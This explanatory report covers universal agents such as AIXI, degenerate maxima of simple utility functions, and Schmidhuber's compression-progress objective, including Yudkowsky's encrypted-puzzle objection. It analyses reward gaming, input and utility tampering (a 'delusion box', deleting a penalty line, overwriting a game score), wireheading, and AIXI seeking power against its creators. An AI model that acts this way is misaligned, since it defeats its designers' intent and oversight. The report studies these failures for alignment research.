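# Utility functions for general agents and the problem of degenerate maximisation

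## General agents, utility functions and degenerate maxima

A utility function assigns a number to each way events might turn out, and an agent that maximises it takes the actions whose outcomes have the highest number on average. Economists use utility functions to describe choices that people already make, but in the theory of artificial intelligence the designer writes the function to give the agent its goal. Choosing a function is easy for a machine that only plays chess (1 for a win, 0 for a loss). It is much harder for a general agent, which should learn and act well in any environment from a very wide class. Several researchers have proposed a single simple objective for such an agent, such as compressing its observations ever better, or seeking surprise, knowledge or control over its surroundings. Critics reply that the policy (a complete rule for choosing actions) that scores highest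 on such an objective is often worthless or harmful by the designer's own standards.

Much of this argument takes place inside one mathematical model of an agent.

### The universal agent

An agent repeatedly sends an action to its environment, which returns an observation each time. The history is the list of all actions and observations so far. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a player who repeatedly guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, and the number of heads and the winnings are the observation. If the coins are biased, the player can discover this only from the history.

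In 2011, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* described such an agent in a compact form that fits a great many goals. The agent consists of a set of possible actions, a set of possible observations and three functions.

The utility function $u$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every possible history. It depends only on the history, so an event that leaves no trace in the history cannot change its value.

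The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it treats every computer program that might be producing its observations as a hypothesis. The prior $\rho$ gives its degree of belief in each program before it sees any evidence. As the history grows, the agent rules out programs whose output contradicts it.

The horizon function $w(t,k)$ is the weight that an agent deciding at time $t$ puts on utility at a later time $k$. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer pulls ahead only after round 640, so which agent does better depends on how much weight the horizon function gives to those later rounds.

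With these parts in hand, the agent can choose its next action, $a^*$. Write $h$ for the history so far, $|h|$ for its length, $t$ for the moment of decision, $ha$ for the history with the action $a$ added at the end, and $hao$ for the same with an observation $o$ after it. The agent takes the action with the highest value, $v_t$:

$$a^* = \operatorname{argmax}_{a} v_t(ha)$$

The value of an action is the average value of the histories it might lead to, where each observation counts in proportion to how probable the agent finds it:

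$$v_t(ha) = \sum_{o} v_t(hao)\, \rho(o \mid ha)$$

The value of a history is its own utility times its weight, plus the value of the best action from there:

$$v_t(h) = u(h)\, w(t,|h|) + \max_{a} v_t(ha)$$

Because this last equation refers back to the one before it, the calculation extends step by step into the future. The agent works through every continuation, assumes that it will also choose well at each later step, and makes the first move of the best plan.

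In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe a small environment with two actions. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each use carries an even chance that the interaction ends before the payment arrives. Suppose successive steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on. Always choosing action 1 is then worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always choosing action 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, because each payment is reduced by both its weight and the chance that the interaction has ended by then. An agent that knows this environment therefore chooses action 1, despite its smaller payment.

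Replacing $u$ and $w$ while keeping the rest gives an agent with a different goal. Ring and Orseau do this to get agents that seek reward, a fixed goal, correct predictions or knowledge.

### AIXI

The best-known member of the family is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Each of AIXI's observations includes a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing, and its utility at each step is the reward received at that step, $u(h) = r_{|h|}$. Its prior gives a program $q$ of $|q|$ bits the weight $2^{-|q|}$. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the shorter one's weight.

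This preference for simple environments is a quantitative form of Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with a type of question found in intelligence tests: what number follows 2, 4, 6, 8? One fourth-degree polynomial fits all four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but people answer 10 because the rule "add two" is much simpler.

AIXI is optimal only on average. As Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI*, no other agent has a higher expected reward when averaged over all computable environments (those that a program could simulate) using AIXI's own weights. Another agent may do better in a particular environment. The weights are a universal prior, which varies with the programming language used to measure program length. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites a result that a badly chosen prior can keep AIXI on an inferior policy forever,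 provided that this policy earns a reasonable amount in the true environment. AIXI is also uncomputable, so programs can only approximate it.

It is still useful, for a reason that bears on everything critics say about simple objectives. When an ordinary learning system behaves badly, one can always blame too little data or a weak search. AIXI and its relatives have no such excuse. If an objective leads even an agent with unlimited computing power to a silly policy, more intelligence will not cure it. (The converse inference, that a limited system with the same objective must end up at the same silly policy, does not follow.)

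### Why anyone wants one simple objective

Legg and Hutter decided against building a goal into the agent because this would limit each agent to one goal. Telling the agent its goal in words would be more flexible, but the agent would have to understand language. A reward signal avoids both problems. The agent always maximises the same number, and whoever controls that number can make it depend on winning a game today and solving a puzzle tomorrow.

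A general agent may, however, face environments where nothing supplies a reward, and even a well-defined task can provide one very late. In chess, only the final result counts, and the player gets no reward for good moves along the way. This makes it attractive to give the agent an objective it can compute at every step from its own history. Such a reward, which comes from the agent's own learning or predictions rather than from the task, is called intrinsic reward.

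Besides being elegant, a simple objective such as "learn as much as you can" assumes almost nothing about the environment. A utility function that refers to people or diamonds has no application in an environment without them. Hibbard (2012) concedes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that objectives of this kind depend on assumptions about the environment and fail when those assumptions are false.

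Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI already explores without any such extra objective, because actions that reduce its uncertainty tend to raise its expected reward, and that it stops once it is certain enough. But it explores for the sake of reward, so it has no reason to explore if no hypothesis with much weight predicts a reward for doing so.

Wyeth and Hutter also move away from reward for safety reasons. AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they administered, so Wyeth and Hutter extend the theory to utility functions that a designer can specify. Designers can then choose the objective freely, but they have to foresee how an agent would maximise it.

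### Degenerate maxima

Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, lays out how that foresight fails. Let $U$ be the utility function that the designer writes down, and $V$ the designer's own standard of what is good. The designer thinks through some set of policies, $\Pi_N$, and finds that one of them, $\pi_1$, has the highest expected $U$. By the standard $V$ it is also a fine policy, so the designer concludes that an agent which maximises $U$ will do good. The agent, however, searches a larger set, $\Pi_M$. This set contains $\pi_1$ as well, but it also contains a policy $\pi_0$ that never occurred to the designer, with

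$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_0] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_1] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_0] \ll \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_1].$$

If nothing in $\Pi_M$ scores higher, the agent follows $\pi_0$. A policy like this, which scores highest on the stated utility function but achieves little or nothing of what the designer wanted, is a degenerate maximum. In Arbital's simplest example, programmers tell an AI to produce smiles, expecting it to make people happy, but it turns all the matter within reach into tiny molecular smiley faces. In another example, a compression-seeking agent sets up devices that encrypt dull data and later give the agent the key.

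The designer has made no mistake in comparing the policies on the list. The list was too short.

Ring and Orseau give the example of a robot that is meant to explore. Rewarding it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles is not enough, since it will soon find that driving in circles is optimal. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the robot runs for 1,000 steps in a large hall, and $U$ gives it 1 point for each step forward and subtracts 10 for each collision. The designer cares about $V$, the number of floor squares the robot visits.

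| Policy (all figures invented) | Steps forward | Collisions | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Drive straight on regardless | 900 | 50 | 400 | 60 |
| Look around, steer and explore | 850 | 3 | 820 | 400 |
| Circle on a bare patch of floor | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 12 |

The designer has considered standing still, reckless driving and careful exploration. $U$ and $V$ rank these three in the same order, which must look like excellent evidence for $U$. But circling scores higher on $U$ than any of them, because a robot that never stops to look around wastes no steps, and it visits 12 squares.

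Arbital suggests that an intelligent designer might miss this solution because people who look for ways to achieve a goal look among the ways they would like. A designer who wants a map of the hall gives little thought to driving in circles. Testing may not reveal the problem either. In a cluttered laboratory with no clear space wide enough to drive in a circle, careful exploration might be the best policy available, and the robot would pass every trial until someone moved it to the hall.

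The natural response is to patch the objective, for example by deducting half a point for every step with the wheels turned. Circling would then score 500. But long laps around the edge of the hall, with only 40 turned steps at the corners, would still score 980, and the robot would see nothing new after the first lap. According to Arbital, when a penalty rules out one bad policy, the next-best policy is generally expected to be a similar one in many cases. Rewarding the robot only for squares it has not visited before would work much better. But that fix works because the designer has now written down $V$, which was easy for a floor but is harder for whatever people want from a general agent.

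Arbital also makes a stronger claim, that the maxima of simple objectives will *systematically* miss what people value. It argues that human values take a great deal of information to specify, so hoping for a short formula with the same peak is like hoping for a 1,000-byte program that prints something close to *Hamlet*. The argument is persuasive that no short $U$ will match $V$ everywhere. However, the two functions only need to agree near the top of $U$, and two functions can differ almost everywhere and still share a good maximum. A critic can therefore use the schema as a guide to what to look for, but must still produce the $\pi_0$ for each proposed objective.

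### Three ways to reach one

Even a reward for each new square can be exploited, because the count depends on the robot's sensors and on the program that does the counting. An agent can raise its score by manipulating either.

**Made-to-order stimulus.** The agent arranges the outside world so that it feeds the objective. The robot shoves the chairs against the wall to clear a ring of floor, then drives round it. Its sensors are accurate and its scoring program is intact; it really is moving forward without hitting anything. (Circling on a patch that was already bare is a mild form of the same thing.)

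In **input tampering**, the agent alters its observations or reward signal before they reach it. For example, the robot plays a recorded "no contact" signal into its bump sensor's socket and then drives into the furniture.

In **utility tampering**, the agent alters the utility function or program it uses to judge outcomes. For example, a robot might delete the line of code that subtracts 10 points for a collision.

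With a made-to-order stimulus, every part of the equations still works as intended. Input tampering breaks the link between the observation $o$ and the world, and Ring and Orseau represent any device that can do this by what they call a delusion box. Utility tampering changes $u$, which the equations above cannot represent because they keep $u$ outside the environment, where no action can reach it. Real machines don't protect $u$ in this way. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes how, in some versions of Super Mario, a particular series of moves inside the game makes the console run arbitrary code, which a capable enough player could use to set the score directly.

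This report adopts its own three-way division for convenience. The closest published division, by Everitt and colleagues, separates tampering with the reward function from tampering with the information it receives. It excludes what they call gaming, where an agent exploits a badly written reward function without altering the machinery, so it doesn't cover the robot on its cleared ring. Everitt and colleagues also count interference with the reward function's *output* as tampering with the function, whereas this report classes changes to the reward signal on its way to the agent as input tampering.

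Both sorts of tampering are commonly called wireheading, a term that goes back to an experiment on rats. Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* that a current in the brain could serve as a reward. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the rats would press a lever continually just for a brief pulse. Olds first suspected such an effect when a rat in an open field kept returning to the place where it had last received a shock, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999).

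Writers on AI usually add that the rats neglected to eat, but they disagree about what the wire corresponds to in a machine. Hibbard likens it to the delusion box, which changes what an agent observes, while Everitt and colleagues treat the same rats as an example of tampering with the reward function.

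## Rewarding an agent for compressing its history better

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposes rewarding a learning agent whenever it finds a way to store its history in fewer bits. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) illustrates the idea with physics. Someone who knows Newton's law of gravity need not record a falling apple's position at every instant, because they can calculate most of that information from the law. Einstein's general relativity then accounts for many of the deviations from Newton's law. No general method can find the shortest program for a given set of data, so physics advances step by step, and Schmidhuber wants to reward each improvement.

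A compressor is a program that rewrites data in fewer bits without losing any of it, which works only if the data contain some regularity. Any predictor that gives probabilities can be used as a compressor. An event takes one bit to record if the predictor gave it a probability of 1/2, and ten bits if the probability was 1/1,024, so a better predictor produces a shorter record.

### The four parts

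The agent begins by storing every action, observation and reward in raw form. Schmidhuber defends this with an estimate for the human brain. He assumes 10^14 synapses storing 6 bits each, reserves half of that capacity for raw data and spreads that half over a lifetime of 3 × 10^9 seconds. This leaves about 100,000 bits per second, roughly what a film of reasonable resolution needs.

Next, the agent spends part of its computing time improving its compressor, which might be a neural network that learns to predict some of the stored data from the rest.

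The third part is the reward. Write $h(\le t+1)$ for the history up to step $t+1$, $p(t)$ for the compressor the agent had at step $t$, and $C(p,h)$ for the number of bits that $p$ needs for the history $h$. In its simplest form, the intrinsic reward is the number of bits saved:

$$r_{\text{int}}(t+1) = C\big(p(t),\, h(\le t+1)\big) - C\big(p(t+1),\, h(\le t+1)\big)$$

$C$ has to include the length of the compressor. Otherwise a compressor could hold a copy of the entire history and appear to need no further bits. The old and new compressors must also be compared on the same history. Suppose the old one needed 600 bits for yesterday's history and would need 720 for today's longer one. If the new one needs 650 bits for today's history, the agent has saved 70 bits.

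Finally, a reinforcement learner (a program that learns from reward which actions to take) chooses the actions. It maximises the expected sum of all future intrinsic reward, so it may accept a period of little intrinsic reward to reach something it can learn from. Schmidhuber's *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)* gives the example of a room with red and blue boxes. Every red box holds a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box holds a generator of random noise. The learner soon discovers the simple policy of opening the next unopened red box.

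In universal-agent terms, Schmidhuber replaces the utility function and leaves the rest of the agent open, so any compressor and any reinforcement learner can be used. Learning is hard, though, because evaluating a compressor on a long history takes time, and the reward may arrive many steps after the action that earned it.

### Beauty and interest

Schmidhuber uses the same quantities to define two words from aesthetics. For an observer $O$ at time $t$, the subjective beauty $B(D,O(t))$ of some data $D$ is greater the fewer bits the observer's present compressor needs for $D$. (He actually writes that beauty is proportional to the number of bits, but all his examples run the other way.) A face close to the average of the faces someone has seen is beautiful in this sense, because only its small deviations from the average need recording. Interestingness is the rate at which beauty changes:

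$$I(D,O(t)) \sim \frac{\partial B(D,O(t))}{\partial t}$$

The table below describes an agent that studies three recordings, one made in a dark room, one of white noise and one of an unfamiliar tune. The agent's compressor already works well on recordings of darkness.

| Rounds of study (all figures invented) | Dark room: bits | Reward | White noise: bits | Reward | Tune: bits | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
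| 0 | 10 | – | 1,000 | – | 900 | – |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 700 | 200 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 400 | 300 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 250 | 150 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 200 | 50 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 200 | 0 |

The dark room is the most beautiful of the three throughout, but it gives the agent no reward because the agent can't compress it any further. The noise contains the most information in the usual technical sense, but it also gives no reward, because studying it doesn't make it more compressible. Only the tune rewards the agent. It is most interesting in the second round, when the agent learns fastest, and by the fifth the agent has reason to look for another tune. An agent rewarded for short descriptions would have stayed in the dark room, and one rewarded for surprise would have stayed with the noise, a failure covered in a later section.

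### What Schmidhuber thinks the drive explains

On this account, physicists devise experiments to produce data that obey a law they do not yet know. Artists and comedians combine familiar things so that the whole has a shorter description than the parts had separately. Science differs from art mainly in that scientists write the regularity down, while someone looking at a painting may only feel that the parts fit together. People choosing a song avoid one they have just heard ten times, or one whose rhythm and harmony are entirely unfamiliar. Schmidhuber also describes learning to juggle after the age of 25. Each time he kept the balls up for another second or two, he saw an "idiotic grin" on his face in the mirror, and his small daughter later grinned in the same way when she first stood up.

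These examples are appealing but weak evidence, because the observer's compressor can be adjusted to suit almost any taste. Under the theory, Schönberg's twelve-tone music is unpopular because most listeners cannot find its regularities, and people trained in it like it because they can. Without an independent measure of what a listener can learn, it is hard to name a preference that would count against the theory. Schmidhuber does propose a proper test, in which people try to predict sequences of events and rate their pleasure as they improve. Pleasure should peak when predictions are improving fastest and vanish when they stop improving. He also cites Baldi and Itti, who found in 2005 that a related measure explained some patterns of human visual attention better than certain earlier approaches.

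A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009), who heard Schmidhuber present the theory at a conference, suspected that finding the essence of things is only one part of intelligence. The reporter wrote that there may be fractals behind Jackson Pollock's *Autumn Rhythm*, but people admire the painting, not the equations.

Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, had already postulated that intelligent agents either do work this way or should. The objection applies only to the first possibility, because compression progress could be a good objective for a machine even if it explains very little about jokes.

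### Why build it in, and what he leaves open

AIXI already explores whenever it expects exploration to bring reward, but Schmidhuber argues for adding curiosity by hand because real agents have limited computing power. The theorems about universal agents ignore constant factors in running time, which may be enormous. A real agent can execute only so many instructions per second, say ten trillion, and outside reward is often rare. Schmidhuber thinks curiosity is so widely useful that an agent should not have to spend computation discovering this from scratch.

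Schmidhuber treats curiosity as only one part of an agent's reward. The total reward is $r(t) = g(r_{\text{ext}}(t), r_{\text{int}}(t))$, where $r_{\text{ext}}$ is the external reward, such as a penalty for hitting a wall, and $r_{\text{int}}$ is the curiosity reward. The simplest choice of $g$ is to add the two. The designer must then decide how many saved bits offset one collision, and Schmidhuber gives no rule for this. His formal treatment concentrates on the case where external reward is zero.

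He also assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help an agent with its other tasks, and explicitly ignores the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat". This is a large assumption for an agent that experiments on its surroundings. The formula has no term for the damage an experiment causes, so only the external reward can restrain the agent.

Schmidhuber's group built several systems that approximated this idea. In 1990 they used a recurrent neural network (one that keeps a memory of earlier inputs) to predict observations, and rewarded the agent in proportion to the network's errors, on the optimistic assumption that large errors would lead to learning. The 1991 version rewarded improvement instead. A second network learned to predict how much the first would change, so it could learn that noise produced large errors but little lasting change. In 1995 the reward became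 the distance between the agent's beliefs before and after an observation, measured by relative entropy, which translates directly into bits saved. The 1997 system had two modules that wrote small programs as experiments and bet against each other on the results, so each profited by finding a regularity the other had not learned. Schmidhuber reports that intrinsic reward in the systems from 1991 onwards could substantially speed up the collection of external reward. None of the systems applied the full formula, because they evaluated progress on only part of the history to save time.

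### Whether the reward pays only for learning

That shortcut matters, as Mittal and Gupta (2026) show in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it.) They measure progress on a "sealed audit", a fixed body of test data that the agent cannot choose, alter or inspect. Let $\mathcal{E}(\theta)$ be the average prediction loss on this data of a model in state $\theta$. If the reward at each step is the fall in that loss, the intermediate terms cancel and the total is

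$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \mathcal{E}(\theta_0) - \mathcal{E}(\theta_T)$$

An agent's total reward then cannot exceed its actual improvement. Random data also cannot provide reward forever, because the loss stops falling once the model predicts the data as well as their randomness allows.

The guarantee fails if the designer rewards improvements but ignores setbacks. An agent whose loss goes from 3 to 2, back to 3 and down to 2 again has improved by 1 but collects a reward of 2, and it can repeat the cycle indefinitely by forgetting and relearning. The guarantee also fails if the agent is scored on data it selects itself. In Mittal and Gupta's experiments, progress measured this way overstated progress on the audit by about 40 times. A fixed test set is also unsafe if the model can memorise it. Training directly on a test set of only 24 items produced an apparent gain of 2.39, while performance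 on fresh data fell by 1.50.

Another experiment used different rewards to choose what a model practised on, from 24 families of learnable grid puzzles and 8 of pure noise. With prediction error as the reward, the model spent 50% of its practice on noise and reached a final accuracy of 0.338, compared with 22% and 0.387 for audited progress. Choosing at random did nearly as well as audited progress, with 25% of practice on noise and an accuracy of 0.376. A scheduler that was told in advance which puzzles were learnable reached only 0.391, so the experiment left little room for any reward to improve on random choice.

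Schmidhuber's full formula falls between the audited reward and the unsafe ones. It penalises the agent for forgetting, because the old data stay in the history. But the history grows, and the agent chooses what goes into it. The reward summed over a lifetime equals, apart from a constant for the initial compressor, the number of bits needed to encode the data when they were new minus the number needed at the end. This total has no upper bound. An agent can keep getting reward by finding data that look complicated at first and turn out to be simple, as a good scientist should, but it can also do so by making such data for itself.

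A sealed audit closes that gap, but someone has to decide beforehand what is worth predicting, and the agent earns no more reward once its model has learned to predict it.

### Forecasting progress

A system meant to improve itself without end needs rewards that do not run out and a way to tell where to look for progress before doing the work. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) considers a system that alternates between learning from data and generating new data or tasks to learn from, such as a language model trained on its own output. Doing this naively is known to make models deteriorate, so the system has to pick out material that it has not yet learned but could learn. Compression progress is of limited use in making this choice because the agent can measure it only after learning from the material. The paper therefore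 redefines interestingness as a forecast of future compression progress.

One could train a second model to make the forecast, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber see several difficulties. The things that are interesting change as the system learns, each training example for the second model may require an entire training run, and it is hard to tell which item in a large batch produced an improvement. They instead ask how much one can infer from the record of past progress alone.

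The main tool is the complexity-runtime profile. Let $x$ be the string of bits formed by attaching the new object to the system's current compressed knowledge, and let $K^r(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ within $r$ steps. The profile plots this length against $r$. As $r$ increases, the length can only stay level or fall, and each drop is a breakthrough that became possible with more computation. For example, if there is only time to copy out the first million decimal digits of π, their shortest description takes about 3.3 million bits. Once there is time to calculate π, a very short program suffices, and the profile drops sharply.

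Suppose someone has watched a profile up to a cutoff $t$ and saw the last drop at $m$. How likely is another? If $n$ is the length of the string in bits, the probability is

$$2^{-(t-m)+O(\log n)}$$

so each further unit without a breakthrough halves the chance of one, and the expected number of bits still to be saved falls at the same rate. The term $O(\log n)$ is a margin of error that grows with the logarithm of the string's length. For a string of a million bits, that logarithm is about 20, so the formula says little about gaps of 20 units or fewer.

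The result comes from counting strings. If the shortest description found so far has $k$ bits and the last drop came at $m$, about $m$ of those bits describe structure and the other $k-m$ describe patternless detail. Because the detail is arbitrary, roughly $2^{k-m}$ strings have this profile and no further drop. Strings with another drop at $t$ or beyond need at least $t$ bits for structure, leaving about $k-t$ for detail, so there are only about $2^{k-t}$ of them. The ratio of the second group to the first is about $2^{-(t-m)}$. The size and number of earlier drops hardly matter, though practical methods often use the size of the latest improvement instead.

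This result measures time on a scale where position $k$ stands for the longest that any program of $k$ bits can run before halting. This quantity, called the Busy Beaver function, grows faster than any computable function. The scale makes the theorem independent of any particular machine, but most of the running times on it are physically impossible.

The count above treats all strings of the same length as equally probable. Herrmann and Schmidhuber call this the length prior, and compare it to a monkey typing the string at random. Under the algorithmic prior, the monkey types a program and the string is the program's output. This favours strings with short descriptions, as AIXI's prior favours simple environments. The chance of a further drop still declines exponentially, but from a higher level. Suppose the best description so far has 300 bits and the cutoff is at 199. If there is another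 drop, the expected saving under the length prior is about 2 bits, because strings with nearly 300 bits of content outnumber all the simpler ones. The algorithmic prior gives simpler strings more weight, which cancels their smaller number, so the expected saving is about 50 bits. A drop is also about 100 times as probable under the algorithmic prior, so expected progress is about 2,500 times as large. This ratio grows with the square of the distance between the best description and the cutoff.

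They also consider a speed prior, which penalises programs for their running time as well as their length. Under this prior, the chance of further progress is close to zero, though they attribute this partly to the extreme running times in the theory.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran every short program in three very different systems for up to 100,000 steps each to test whether the pattern holds in ordinary computing time.

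| System | How it computes | Programs run |
|---|---|---|
| 2-Tag | Repeatedly removes two symbols from the front of a word and adds others at the end, by rules with a combined length of up to 13 | about 120 million |
| Rule 110 | Updates a ring of 512 cells, each according to its own state and its two neighbours'; starting patterns of up to 25 bits | about 34 million |
| Brainfuck | Runs programs of up to 11 instructions in a minimal programming language | about 2.3 billion |

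The experiments traced the profile of every output that several programs produced at different speeds, and compared the time since the last drop with the progress still to come. In all three systems, the longer the wait had been, the less progress remained. The expected remaining progress was highest under the algorithmic prior. Under the speed prior, it was higher than in the theory, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly.

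These experiments show that the result does not depend on impossible running times, but the objects were outputs of tiny programs, weighted by the same priors as in the theory, so the result may not hold for the data a learning system would meet. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) stress in *Position*, an earlier version of the argument, that the forecast is highly sensitive to which objects the world contains. Weather and living things seem to offer new regularities at every scale, as do some artificial objects such as the Mandelbrot set. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect a long record of discoveries to be a better guide for such objects than the date of the last discovery, but nobody has yet defined a prior that favours them. An experienced system could also use an object's content, and forecast more discoveries from a mathematical proof than from a noisy recording. Without such knowledge, the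 forecast depends only on the profile, so a puzzle the agent made for itself would rate as highly as a law of nature with the same record.

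## The objection that the agent would manufacture its own puzzles

Schmidhuber presented compression progress as an objective for agents at the Singularity Summit in New York on 3 October 2009. In the question period, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, described how an agent could score far higher on this objective than by doing science. According to Arbital, the agent would build objects that generate random secret keys, use them to encrypt long runs of 1s or 0s, and later show the agent the keys. Each key would reveal that what had looked like noise was perfectly regular, which counts as an enormous gain in compression.

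Yudkowsky told the story again in a 2016 talk at Stanford, presented in *AI Alignment* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He also wrote for Arbital, so both accounts come from his side, and no reply from Schmidhuber has been found. A reporter for The New Atlantis covered Schmidhuber's talk live and did not mention the exchange. Schmidhuber's *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)* lists three recordings of the talk, the longest 40 minutes, but they may not include the questions.

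Arbital also attributes to Schmidhuber the claim that gain in compression is the best and most moral utility function for an AI. The New Atlantis reported only a theory of curiosity, art and humour, and in his papers curiosity is one part of the agent's reward. He may have put it more strongly on stage, or Yudkowsky may have remembered it that way. Readers can check the objection either way, because it rests on arithmetic.

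### A million zeros

A cipher scrambles data according to a key, and anyone who has the key can unscramble it. Suppose a device draws a random 128-bit key, encrypts a million zeros with it and sends the result to the agent. The output of a good cipher looks like a million coin tosses to anyone without the key, so the agent's compressor can't shorten it. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys, so an agent that tested ten trillion per second would need about a billion billion years to try them all.

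So far the agent has received no reward, because Schmidhuber's formula compares the old and new compressors on the same history, and both need a million bits for the new material. The formula also doesn't penalise the agent for taking in data that it can't compress.

Then the device shows the agent the key. The agent's compressor can now replace the million bits with a short instruction to encrypt a million zeros under this key. Once the compressor contains a program for the cipher, the instruction needs 128 bits for the key and a few more for the rest. The agent earns nearly a million bits, and the device draws a new key.

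Schmidhuber's agents get bored with anything they have already learned, but whether they would get bored with this game depends on how the designer measures compression. Schmidhuber describes a model that predicts each event from the events before it. A key that arrives after the encrypted block can't help the old model predict that block, however many rounds the agent has already played. The new model can store the key and predict the block perfectly, so the agent earns nearly a million bits in every round.

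The result is different if the compressor works on the whole history at once. After a few rounds it will have learned the rule that a key follows each block. The old compressor can then apply this rule to the latest key as well as the new compressor can, so the saving is zero. To keep getting reward, the agent would have to vary the cipher or disguise the key, which is harder but not impossible.

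The device has to choose the key, because the history includes the agent's own actions and the agent would have nothing to discover if it had picked the key itself. In this report's terms, the device is a made-to-order stimulus. The agent's sensors are accurate, its compressor really has improved, and nobody has tampered with the formula.

### What a compressor with unlimited time would gain

Looks's two-page conference paper *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010) discusses a version of the objection that he credits to Steve Rayhawk. Rayhawk used a pseudorandom number generator, which expands a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. It turns a seed of $n$ bits into a sequence of $2^n$ bits. The agent needs about $2^n$ bits to store this sequence without the seed, but only about $n$ bits with it. The saving can be arbitrarily large, yet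 most people would find it very uninteresting.

Looks points out that the size of the saving depends on how the agent measures a description. Suppose only the program's length matters, not its running time. For the million zeros, the compressor can store the first 128 or so bits of the encrypted block, with an instruction to try every key until one reproduces them and then print the rest. This description is about as short as one that contains the key, so learning the key saves almost nothing.

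Schmidhuber also proposes a measure that includes running time, in which halving the time is worth as much as saving one bit. Running for $2^k$ steps therefore adds $k$ bits to a program's length. Looks applies a logarithmic time penalty of this kind to Rayhawk's sequence. Testing every seed takes about $n2^n$ steps, which counts as $n + \log n$ bits, whereas the total with the seed known is about $n$ bits. Knowing the seed therefore saves only $\log n$ bits, or 7 bits if $n$ is 128.

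That very small figure depends on the length of the sequence. A 128-bit seed would give a sequence of $2^{128}$ bits, which no agent could read, and printing it would take nearly as long as finding the seed. A 20-bit seed gives a manageable sequence of about a million bits, but there are only about a million such seeds, and an ordinary computer could test them all in moments. Yudkowsky's example avoids both problems because the length of the data does not depend on the length of the key. The table gives the figures, counting one step for each bit tested or printed and leaving out the few bits needed for the cipher program and the number of zeros.

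| How the agent measures its description of a million encrypted zeros | Bits without the key | Bits with the key | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only, with unlimited time | 128 | 128 | 0 |
| Length plus the logarithm of running time | 128 + 135 = 263 | 128 + 20 = 148 | 115 |
| Length only, with a fixed number of steps per second | 1,000,000 | 128 | 999,872 |

A saving of 115 bits is not worth building a device for. But the saving is this small because the logarithmic charge counts a search of $2^{135}$ steps as 135 bits. No real agent could carry out that search, and an agent that hasn't carried it out cannot tell the block from noise.

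Schmidhuber made his proposal for observers with limited computing power. He writes that in practice the compressor will be able to spend only a constant number of instructions per second on new data. This puts the agent in the bottom row of the table. Looks also concludes that the pathology can't occur if running time is unlimited, but that compression progress was never meant for agents with unlimited running time.

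Unlimited time would be a poor answer to the objection anyway, because it would eliminate not only the puzzles but also much of the learning that Schmidhuber wants to reward. A compressor that could try every program would find all the regularities in its data as soon as it had the data, so the agent would get no reward for working out Newton's law from observations it had already recorded.

### Weights and impatience

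Looks suggests weighting progress differently for different data, with zero weight for a pseudorandom sequence and positive weight for the contents of books or images of faces. He calls this weighted compression progress and admits it is less elegant, though perhaps more practical. He thinks people already work this way. They care about faces and personal relationships to begin with, and in his view even music and mathematics are worth compressing only because they are grounded in bodily experience.

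But somebody has to write the weights, which is a large task if human values are as complex as Arbital maintains. Crude weights would also let the agent repeat the trick in a new form. For example, if the weights favour text in books, the agent can print its encrypted blocks in books.

The example is a weaker objection to Schmidhuber's account of *people* than it first appears. Someone who learns a 128-bit key can't decrypt a million bits in their head, so their own compressor makes no progress. Schmidhuber's theory treats patterns that are too hard to understand as boring, so it predicts the boredom that Looks expects.

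Looks has another reservation about the theory as an account of people, which concerns impatience. In standard utility theory, people value a reward $r$ that is $t$ steps away at $r\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Experiments suggest that people and many animals value it at roughly $r/(1+t)$ instead, which economists and psychologists call hyperbolic discounting. Someone who discounts this way changes their mind as a reward approaches. If they can have 6 bits of compression progress now or 10 bits one step later, they value the choices at 6 and 5 and take the 6. Ten steps earlier, they valued the same choices at about 0.55 and 0.83 and planned to wait for the 10. A person with $\gamma = 1/2$ would also take the 6, but would have planned to do so from the start.

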